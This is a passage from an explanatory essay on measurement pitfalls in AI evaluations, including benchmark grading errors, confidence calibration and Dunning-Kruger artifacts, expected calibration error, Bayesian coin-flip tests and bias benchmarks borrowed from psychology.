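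False passes do occur. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Most of the faults would cause correct solutions to fail, but human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of tasks the main fault was tests weak enough to let an incomplete solution pass.

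Using an AI model as the auditor makes it easier to check every answer, but the auditor may make the same mistakes as the tested model or accept whatever answer it sees. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to find errors in physics solutions. When they falsely told the models that a flawed solution's answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they told the models the true answer. When they gave the models a false "correct" answer for a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points.

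A better audit draws random samples from both the passes and the failures and hides the grader's verdict from the reviewers. Ideally, each reviewer solves the question before seeing the key or any model's answer. The auditor then scales up the errors in each sample to the size of its group. In the example above, a sample of 100 passes would contain about 6 false passes, and a sample of 100 failures would contain about 25 false failures. Scaled up to all 800 passes and 200 failures, that is about 50 errors of each kind, so the score stays at 80%.

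Sánchez carried out an audit much like this. He fixed the sampling plan in advance and reviewed 84 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. An automated second grader had agreed with the original marks on 39 answers (25 passes and 14 failures), and he confirmed all 39. It had changed another 34 from fail to pass, and he judged four of these changes too lenient. He also found a question whose answer key required a detail the question didn't ask for. Three models had included this detail in some of their answers and the other three had not, so the faulty key created a difference between them.

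Sánchez was the only reviewer and had also designed the test, so a second reviewer might have disagreed with some of his verdicts. He also checked only 25 passes, and as he notes, finding no errors among them still allows a false-pass rate of up to about 13%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking about 380 passes without finding an error.

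## Confidence tests: overconfidence and the Dunning-Kruger pattern

Researchers often ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a model that states 90% confidence on average and gets 70% of answers right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

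Filtered test sets distort this measure too, since even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because it missed them. In the early 1990s, psychologists raised a similar objection to tests of human confidence. Harvey (1997) reported that some overconfidence remained even after researchers had accounted for how the questions were chosen.

The best-known claim about confidence is the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic and grammar overestimated themselves most, while the best performers, if anything, underestimated themselves. They argued that weak performers lack the skill they need to notice their mistakes.

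*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper comparing AI models' behavior to the Dunning-Kruger effect, pointed to cases where GPT-4 was confident and wrong, and others where models were right but unsure. Such cases are not evidence of the effect, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong and three in ten of its 30%-confidence answers right.

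### How weak performers come to look overconfident

The usual analysis compares overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy (C − A), with accuracy (A). A therefore appears on both sides of the comparison, with a minus sign on one. If confidence rises by b points for each extra point of accuracy, overconfidence changes by b − 1 points. Whenever b is below 1, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. If confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between C − A and A is −0.71.

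Noise in measured accuracy is enough to produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and all state 70% confidence, every one is perfectly calibrated. But if an analyst gives each model 20 questions and sorts the models by score, the bottom quarter will average about 57% and the top quarter about 83% by chance. The "weak" models will then look overconfident and the "strong" ones underconfident, each by about 13 points.

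This is regression to the mean. On 20 new questions both groups would score about 70%, and the pattern would vanish. An analyst can avoid the artifact by using half the questions to identify the weak models and the other half to measure their overconfidence. Lengthening the test to 1,000 questions per model would also shrink the bottom quarter's apparent overconfidence to less than 2 points.

Real differences in ability reduce the artifact but do not remove it. For perfectly calibrated models, b, the slope of confidence on score, equals the share of score variance that comes from true ability. If ability and noise contribute equally, b is 0.5, and a model that scores 10 points lower looks 5 points more overconfident on average.

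Suppose every model states 80% confidence regardless of its accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 50% is then overconfident by 30 points, and one with 95% is underconfident by 15. This pattern would persist with a longer test or new questions because it comes from a real fault in the models, whose confidence does not change with their accuracy. But the weak models are no worse at judging their own accuracy than the strong ones, which have smaller errors only because their accuracy is closer to 80%.

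Kruger and Dunning's explanation also requires that weak performers be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An analyst can test this by comparing each model's average confidence in its right answers with its average confidence in its wrong answers. If every model reports 80% confidence in every answer, the difference is zero for weak and strong models alike.

The limits of the scale can add to the pattern. Someone who will score near zero has little room to guess too low, so most wrong guesses will be too high, and the reverse holds near the top. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, built these limits into a statistical model and argued that the pattern in people needs no psychological explanation. Psychologists still disagree. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* points to experiments, including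 two of Kruger and Dunning's own, that seem to count against regression to the mean as the whole explanation. A 2024 study of people, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### Random error in stated confidence

Noise in the confidence ratings has a different effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question but gives a confidence rating of 50%, 70% or 90% at random. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but it is overconfident by 20 points when its rating is 90% and underconfident by 20 points when its rating is 50%.

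Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to reconcile two bodies of research on people. Researchers who grouped judgments by stated confidence had found overconfidence, while those who grouped them by true probability had found that people were too cautious. People whose private judgments are perfectly calibrated would show both patterns if they added random error when stating them.

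Harvey objected that those who call overconfidence a regression artifact are using the word for something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Whether an AI model is overconfident also depends on what the word means. The model's answers rated 90% are right less often than that, which is a real problem for anyone who acts on the ratings, whatever the cause, but it is not evidence that the model generally rates itself too highly.

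### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the pattern in six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions per language. To measure absolute confidence, the researchers had each model give a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. To measure relative confidence, they showed it two questions at a time and recorded which one it reported more confidence in answering. They converted these choices into ratings like those used in chess, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

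The paper defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, but its correlation tables use absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which does not include accuracy. This quantity cannot measure overestimation, because the relative ratings only rank the questions. A model that is sure of every answer and a model that is sure of none will both have relative ratings that range from near 0 to near 1.

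The main correlation between this difference and accuracy, +0.775, also has the wrong sign for the claim. If the difference did measure overconfidence, the best performers would be the most overconfident. The researchers acknowledge this beside one table, writing that overestimation is "higher for models and domains that are more high performing", but their abstract reports the opposite.

The same table has separate rows for languages and for models, but the two sets of numbers are identical, including a p-value of 1.797 × 10⁻⁸. That p-value fits a comparison of 37 languages. With six models, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07. Six models without ties cannot even produce a rank correlation of 0.775, since the nearest possible value is 0.771. The rows for models are probably a copy of the rows for languages. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline for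 a separate test with eight languages.

The paper's graphs are better evidence because they compare confidence with accuracy. They show greater overconfidence for weaker models and for rarer languages such as COBOL and Ceylon. Noise in the accuracy measurements explains little of this. Most languages had 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points, and Ceylon's 90 questions give about 5 points. A more likely explanation is that confidence changes too little with accuracy, which would produce the same graphs even if weaker models had no special difficulty recognizing their own poor performance.

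Noise is a bigger problem in one of the paper's extensions, where the researchers treated repeated samples from a model as separate participants. Samples from the same model have the same true accuracy, so any difference in their scores is due to chance. An analysis of confidence minus accuracy would then produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern from chance alone, as it did with the 100 imaginary models.

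The researchers mention regression to the mean, citing Magnus and Peresetsky, and list a purely statistical cause as one of three possible explanations. However, they do not test it, and they recommend further work only on the two cognitive explanations. They could have tested it with their existing data by checking whether weaker models are worse than stronger ones at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

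### Expected calibration error

Many studies reduce calibration to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 70–80%, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, ignoring signs:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers.

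A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0 with unlimited data, but a positive one with limited data. In a bin of ten answers with an average confidence of 75%, for example, the model can get seven or eight right but not seven and a half, so the gap is at least 5 points. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a gap in one bin cannot cancel a gap in another. For a perfectly calibrated model with ten answers in each of ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.10, and an analyst would conclude that the model's confidence is typically off by 10 points.

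This finite-sample bias is roughly 0.31 × √(number of bins ÷ number of answers) if confidence is spread evenly over the scale, or about 0.03 with 1,000 answers in ten bins. It is smaller for a model whose confidence is nearly always close to 100%, because its accuracy varies less by chance.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence ratings of a real image classifier. They computed its calibration error from 200 answers in 15 bins. Across a million repetitions, the standard method consistently indicated substantial miscalibration.

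Bins can also hide real errors. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on questions it always gets right and 100% on questions it gets right 80% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common and fall in the same bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. The measured gap is zero, although every rating is off by 20 points. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found this kind of cancellation in an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures. With the usual 15 bins, the classifier's calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

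To correct the upward bias, Kumar and colleagues studied an estimator that comes from weather forecasting. It squares the gap in each bin and subtracts the part that chance would be expected to produce:

(accuracy_b − confidence_b)² − accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b)/(n_b − 1)

In the bin with 75% confidence, eight right answers out of ten give 0.0025 − 0.0178 = −0.0153. Negative results like this offset positive ones in other bins, so a calibrated model averages zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected version, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

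Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers rather than bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, which assumes that a sensible model is right more often when it is more confident. But better estimators cannot make up for a very small test. With fewer than 500 answers, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect calibration error only when it exceeded 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. Many tests of language models are far too small to detect a 2% error.

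A newer method, from *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), avoids bins. It uses one part of the data to learn whether the model tends to be too confident or too cautious at each level of confidence, then checks these directions on held-back answers. Where the direction is "too confident", each held-back answer contributes its stated confidence minus the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and where it is "too cautious", the outcome minus the confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the contributions average zero, because no direction learned from one part of the data will persist in the other. Wrong directions can only lower the average, so the method tends to underestimate miscalibration.

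Berta and colleagues compared estimators on data for which they knew the true error. On yes-or-no predictions, most methods that learn and measure on the same answers overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34%, but the new method also misses some real error, and its typical estimate was 84% of the true value. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one does not prove that a model is well calibrated.

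### Life tables as an answer key

Average confidence minus average accuracy does not have the bias of the ECE, because positive and negative errors cancel. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this simpler measure for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The 9-point gap still depends on the choice of questions. On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, the models averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, they averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A test-maker could produce almost any average gap by changing the mix of hard and easy questions.

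The law-school puzzles show the Dunning-Kruger pattern much more clearly than the programming study does. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37%, with an average confidence of 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the groups, but confidence differed by only 16. Although there were just 86 puzzles, the standard error of about 5 points is too small to explain these gaps, so the weaker models really were overconfident. These averages don't show whether the weaker models were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

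Puzzles and reading passages differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty of a single kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess of 78 with a margin of 5 years, it is the sum of the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.

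Michael and colleagues score each guess by its known probability of being right, rather than by whether one particular person died at that age. This removes the noise in measured accuracy, so no model can look weak through bad luck. They also set the difficulty in advance, through the margin, instead of inferring it from the models' failures. Regression to the mean therefore cannot create a hard-easy effect here, though it can when an analyst sorts questions by how often models missed them.

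The effect remained. With a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. The guesses were good, with an average chance of success only a few points below the best possible 56.8%. The error was in the stated probabilities, which rose by 46 points between the two margins while the true ones rose by 82.

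The limits of the scale could explain some of this, because random errors around a true value of 10% can be larger upward than downward. But the limits are a poor explanation for the overall averages, which lie near the middle of the scale. For the six ordinary chat models, the average stated figure was 66.5% and the true figure was 52.8%. For the five reasoning models, the average stated figure was 53.5% and the true figure was 54.2%, so they were not overconfident on average, though most still adjusted too little for difficulty.

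Michael and colleagues measured this weak response by how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 that it does not adjust at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had a value of 0.996 and an average confidence of 79.8%, nearly matching the imaginary model that states 80% for every question.

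Some models may have recalled the life tables from their training data. An AI judge found strong signs of this in half of the responses from OpenAI's o3 and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without such signs, the chat models were still overconfident and the hard-easy effect persisted. But this left no more than 45 responses from each of the three reasoning models, so their good calibration on LifeEval may be partly due to recall.

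### Knowing the question and knowing oneself

A model could do well on LifeEval without any self-knowledge, because a margin of one year is hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for self-knowledge more directly in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six tests. They then compared the models in pairs, checking whether the model that said yes did better when the other said no.

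When asked whether they could answer a question, the models predicted their own success hardly more often than chance would predict. Moran and Whiting compared the results with shuffled data that kept each model's overall rate of saying yes, and the small association they found disappeared once they allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. One model's self-assessment was about as informative about another model as about itself. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

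Part of this result may come from measuring confidence with a single yes or no, since a crude measure weakens any correlation. Moran and Whiting also report that confidence stops predicting performance once they drop the items on which all the models agree. Dropping those items removes the easiest and hardest questions, where confidence has the most to predict, which makes the finding less surprising. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models on a graduate economics exam, found something similar without dropping any items. The models recognised the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success.

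If strong models have as little information about their particular abilities as weak ones do, the Dunning-Kruger explanation does not fit, even where the pattern appears.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) avoids most of these problems by comparing a model's confidence in the same answer presented in two ways. The answer to a multiple-choice question appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and the model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct. Since the questions and answers were identical, neither difficulty nor noise in accuracy can explain a difference in confidence.

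Six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, though it was often smaller. (It is related to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as a judge.)

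On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would never have chosen. They therefore measured the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own. Similarly, in one of their six question sets, Michael and colleagues supplied answers, about half of them false, and told the models that these were the models' own. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, but its overconfidence there may partly reflect the wording of the request.

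Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, and report that this lowers the ECE. But they had models rate all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence overall will tend to look like an improvement. The method might help less with the answers a model chooses, most of which are right.

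Their clearest evidence of overconfidence doesn't depend on measuring accuracy. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

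## Tests borrowed from psychology and the choice of norm

The rule that a model's confidence in exclusive options should total 100% comes from probability theory alone. Most tests borrowed from psychology also require an assumption about the model's information, its goal, or the right interpretation of the question. If that assumption is wrong, the analyst will mistake a correct answer to a different question for a bias. More data will not correct the mistake, because the model will keep giving the same correct answer.

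### Three heads in a row

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times and a forecaster must give the probability of heads on the next flip. If she knows that the coin is fair, the answer is 1/2, because the earlier flips tell her nothing about the next one. If the coin may be biased, they do tell her something. A uniform prior treats every possible chance of heads, θ, as equally likely before the first flip. After three heads, Bayes' rule weights each value of θ by θ³, the probability that such a coin would land heads three times. Her forecast is the weighted average of θ:

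∫θ × θ³ dθ ÷ ∫θ³ dθ = (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 4/5

For any record of flips, the same reasoning gives (1 + heads)/(2 + flips).

An analyst who assumes a fair coin will therefore read 4/5 as a belief in streaks, while one who assumes a coin of unknown bias will read 1/2 as a failure to learn. A prompt that mentions only "a coin" allows both assumptions, and a sensible forecaster might give some weight to each. If she is 99% sure that the coin is fair and gives the other 1% to a coin of unknown bias, her forecast of heads should be 51% after three heads and 70% after ten. That 70% is far above the fair-coin norm of 50% and far below the 92% (11/12) that a uniform prior gives.

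A forecast below 1/2 after a run of heads is wrong under all of these assumptions, so when the prompt is vague, it is easier to establish the gambler's fallacy than an excessive belief in streaks.

### What models do with coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared models with an explicit Bayesian norm. They first gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. They then told the models how often the coin landed heads. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, and their predictions mostly didn't reflect this information. Models trained to follow instructions did better, mainly when the coin always or never landed heads.

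Listing actual flips improved the models' predictions more than describing the coin did. Three flips helped considerably, although 100 did not make the predictions perfect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update on evidence much as Bayes' rule requires and go wrong mainly because of their priors.

Even the lean towards heads may be correct, because a base model estimates which word comes next in a text, not how coins behave. If writers mention heads more often than tails, "heads" is the better guess. Some of the models split "tails" into two tokens, apparently because the word was too rare in their training text to get its own. The lean is harder to defend when the prompt gives the coin a 20% chance of heads and the model still predicts heads.

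In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips, then changed without warning to 25% for the next 50. Several models' predictions fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which old flips gradually lose weight. Discounting old flips was a better policy here than the ordinary rule, even though it discards evidence that the ordinary rule keeps. The ordinary rule assumes that the coin never changes, so after a typical run of 100 flips it would forecast heads at 50%, twice the true rate by then.

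In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told seven open models that they were predicting a coin "with an unknown bias" and compared their forecasts with (1 + heads)/(2 + flips) over 100 flips. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones were better at distinguishing between differently biased coins but often went too far towards 0% or 100%, which the researchers interpret as overreaction to the evidence.

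The larger models' apparent overreaction may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. It asked them to "Predict the next flip" with a single letter, A or B, and Samanta and colleagues took the probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. But the best way to predict a flip is to always name the more likely side. With a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, always naming heads is right on 75% of flips, whereas naming heads on a random 75% of flips is right on only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that puts nearly all its probability on the letter for heads has given the best answer to the question in the prompt, yet the test counts it as overconfident. Asking for a numerical probability would show how much of the apparent overreaction comes from this.

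The defence does not apply to the smaller models, since a good predictor would not stay near 50% when the coin is clearly biased. Their forecasts also changed visibly depending on whether the same flips arrived one message at a time or all in one prompt, which is a fault under either norm.

### Noise that looks like bias

Even with the right norm, a systematic error may not have the cause that its name suggests. In *Surprisingly Rational*, a paper on human judgment, Costello and Watts (2014) supposed that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event occurred. They also supposed that people misread each case with a small probability d, as easily in one direction as in the other. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

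(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = P + d × (1 − 2P)

With d = 10%, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 95% gets 86%. A rare event has many more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread, so the mistakes do not cancel. An analyst would see small risks being exaggerated and might look for a psychological reason.

The same noise can make estimates seem to break the laws of probability. Suppose that rain has a probability of 40%, made up of 20% for rain with wind and 20% for rain without it. The average estimates are 42% for rain and 26% for each part, so the parts add up to 52%. In other combinations, the distortions cancel. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should be zero, and the noise doesn't change this on average because the formula adds two estimates and subtracts two. Costello and Watts found that people's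 answers came close to zero on this combination but deviated on others in the way the theory predicts. This is good evidence against the view that people ignore probability theory altogether. But it does not show that noise is the cause, because any rule that pulls all estimates towards 50% in the same proportion would give the same result.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events and for repeated judgments of the same event. The models' answers broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do. Repeated answers varied most for events of moderate probability, as they would if each answer came from a small sample of cases.

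Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory in which a reasoner draws a few examples and then moves the estimate towards 50% because the sample is small. In its simplest form this is the coin rule again: after three examples out of three, the estimate is 4/5 rather than 100%. On this account the deviations are a sensible correction for limited data. Someone who acts on an estimate of 14% for a 5% risk is still misled, and averaging many answers would not help, because the shift affects every answer. An analyst who knows the size of the shift can reverse it, but could not if the model had a separate bias for each kind of question.

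### Relevant evidence scored as bias

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four families of bias. An appendix states that the 1985 basketball study "famously demonstrated" the hot hand fallacy and does not mention the reanalysis. None of the scored results appears to depend on this claim. The family that includes mistakes about randomness has only one scored task, in which a model compares two AI-written answers. The judgment family covers 30 biases, and none of the 17 the paper names involves streaks or random sequences.

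The judgment items have a more serious problem. In one, the model plays a marketing manager and estimates the chance that a planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. A second version adds that a rival recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share. Huang and colleagues count the model as biased if the two estimates differ by more than 10 percentage points.

They define bias as a deviation from a computable correct answer, but nobody can compute the chance that these products will succeed. They instead use the model's own answer to the first version as the standard. Yet the rival's success is evidence that customers want such products, and perhaps also that competition will be tougher. A good forecaster could well change the estimate, and we can't know by how much.

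This scoring also casts doubt on one of the paper's main conclusions, that attempts to reduce judgment biases through the prompt "backfire". When the prompt included instructions to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, the models' answers matched the standard 4.4 percentage points less often. If the added sentence contains a relevant fact, a model that relies more on the facts should move further from the answer it gave without that sentence.

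Huang and colleagues were more critical of their own work on the models' internal states. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to tell "biased" prompts from neutral ones. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even at the first of 80 layers, where the model has done almost no processing. All of the neutral prompts and none of the biased ones began with an instruction to think carefully, and the researchers concluded that the probes were only detecting that instruction.

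In a second version, both prompts contained guidance, one saying that a certain mental shortcut is usually reliable and the other that it is not. The new probes were 94% to 99.8% accurate on average, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the models represent the biases internally. But the two prompts still contained different sentences, so the probes may well have detected the instructions again. The researchers had called near-perfect accuracy in early layers a reliable sign of such a confound. For the judgment family, accuracy averaged 99.8% over the 80 layers, so it must have been at least 85% even in the first layer.

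The last experiment tested whether altering the models' internal activity along learned directions associated with bias would reduce it. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Altering the activity in random directions, which serves the same purpose here as a null simulation, produced most of this reduction, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

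In a classic type of psychology experiment, people write an essay in favour of something they do not believe, and afterwards their stated opinion is closer to the essay's position. The shift is larger if they feel they chose to write the essay. Psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views.

Lehr and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. The ratings moved towards the essay's position, and they moved much further when the prompt gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers saw this as a functional counterpart of a humanlike self.

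Cummins and colleagues objected that the results could be "context window effects". The context window is the text from which a model produces its next words, and it still contained the essay when GPT-4o gave its ratings. People usually learn nothing new about a subject by writing an assigned essay on it, so we expect their opinion to stay the same and look for a special explanation if it changes. A language model, however, bases every answer on all the preceding text, so a page of praise for Putin makes a favourable rating more likely whether or not the model has anything like dissonance. The basic shift in ratings is therefore weak evidence for a humanlike process.

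The effect of choice is better evidence, because the context contained an essay in both conditions, but the objection can be extended to it. An author who freely chose to praise Putin probably likes him more than one who was following orders, so a program that merely continues the text should plausibly give a higher rating after a free choice. Lehr and colleagues defended their interpretation in a reply with new data.

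A cleaner comparison would keep the essay identical and change only whether it is described as written by the model by choice, written by the model on assignment, or written by someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this kind of design to study confidence. If the essay moved the ratings just as far when attributed to someone else, dissonance would not be needed to explain the change. If it moved them further when attributed to the model, the result would still be ambiguous, because the description is also part of the context.

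### When any bet counts as irrational

The gambling study treats stopping at once as the rational choice, and several of its measures depend on that assumption. The "irrationality index" in the first version weights the average share of the balance staked at 0.4. A player who bets $10 of a $100 balance once and then stops scores 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. When the stake was fixed at $10, GPT-4o-mini placed at least one bet in 62% of its games. Counting the other games as zero gives 0.62 × 0.04 = 0.025, which matches the index Lee and colleagues reported. In that condition, the index therefore measures little more than how often the model played.

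The first version also reported "win chasing", a tendency to raise the bet after a win. The models raised their bets after 14.5% of single wins and after 22% of runs of five wins. But a cautious player who always stakes a tenth of the balance also bets more dollars after every win, because the balance has grown.

The prompts can even make large bets sensible. One optional instruction tells the model to set a target amount and base its decisions on it. Suppose it chooses $300. If it stakes the whole $100 at once, it reaches the target 30% of the time. If it bets $10 at a time until it has either $300 or nothing, it succeeds only about 8% of the time, because each extra bet adds to its expected loss. The best way to follow the instruction would therefore count as "extreme betting". However, the model did not have to choose a target above $100, and choosing one in a losing game is itself questionable.

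The norm is easier to defend when the prompt states it. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues let models stake up to $70 per round and told them that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately maximises expected value. Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 15% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, still went bankrupt in 47% of its games, down from 82%. Stating the norm removed most of the apparent recklessness in the first two models, but most of Llama's remained, and ignorance of the odds no longer explains it.

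Another experiment shows that Llama goes wrong mainly when it can change its stake every round. It went bankrupt in 85% of those games, compared with 5% when it chose its stake once at the start and 2% when the stake was fixed at $70. It staked less per round in those games than in the others, but it always bet again after its first loss, which it did 18% of the time when the stake was fixed.

Stated beliefs about the odds provide evidence about a model's reasoning whether or not betting is irrational. In two of the published examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three or four losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", although the prompt gave the win rate as 30%. At that rate, a player loses three times in a row about a third of the time, and the losses don't affect the next spin. This mistake is closer to a belief in streaks than to the gambler's fallacy, which would make a win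 seem due. It is a mistake regardless of what the basketball research shows, because a slot machine with a fixed win rate has no hot or cold periods.

The same words would be more reasonable if the prompt had not given the win rate. Four straight losses on an unknown machine are some evidence that it pays badly, just as three heads are evidence about an unknown coin. Some of the prompts also suggest that the machine may have a hidden pattern, so a model that looks for one is responding to the prompt.

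These examples do not show how common such beliefs are. To measure that, Lee and colleagues searched the models' replies for certain words and phrases, and they acknowledge that no human check has validated the method. Four of the six models talked about patterns more often when they could choose their stakes, and the other two did so less often. A word search can also count a reply that warns against a faulty belief as an example of it. One published example of "loss recovery" is a reply from GPT-4.1-mini that mentions the temptation to raise its bets after three losses and then argues against doing so.

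### Failures under a sound norm

Some tests need almost no assumptions about goals or background knowledge. When Huang and colleagues asked models which of two AI-written answers was better, they showed each pair in both orders. Reversing the order does not change the quality of the answers. Yet GPT-4o-mini chose whichever answer came first both times in 30% of pairs, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%.

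A model that could not tell the two answers apart and chose at random would pick the first one both times in 25% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini's 30% is within sampling error of that figure for 100 pairs, so it may have found many of the answers hard to tell apart. The other two models' results are far above 25% and show a real preference for the first position.

The preference for the first option was stronger in survey questions, such as whether the average family's standard of living will improve. These questions have no correct answer, but a model with a stable opinion would not keep choosing the first option when the researchers shuffled the order. All three models chose it 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

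Models can also do well when the norm is sound. Another set of questions describes two people and asks, for example, which of them is HIV positive, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is clearly "Can't be determined", which is one of the options, and the models chose it 83% to 91% of the time.

*BayesBench* includes a similar test of whether a model's judgment depends on who is telling the story. The models assessed posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. They received the facts either as an observer or from a simulated author in a conversation. In conversation, they put a lower probability on the author being at fault, so their errors increased where Reddit users had blamed the author and decreased where they had not. This shift is a problem whether or not Reddit's verdicts are right, because the underlying facts were the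 same, although the conversations worded them differently. By the end of the conversations, the overall accuracy of most models had changed little.

### Results that depend on the wording

A bias can be real and statistically significant with one prompt and absent with another. With the basic slot-machine prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in the experiments that varied the maximum stake. With all five optional instructions added and a maximum stake of $70, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56%, respectively, of the games in which they chose their own stakes.

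Smaller changes can matter too. Lee and colleagues added a worked example of either cautious or escalating bets to the prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. Both examples contained an arithmetic error that overstated winnings, by more in the escalating example. In the other five comparisons with commercial models, the example made no clear difference.

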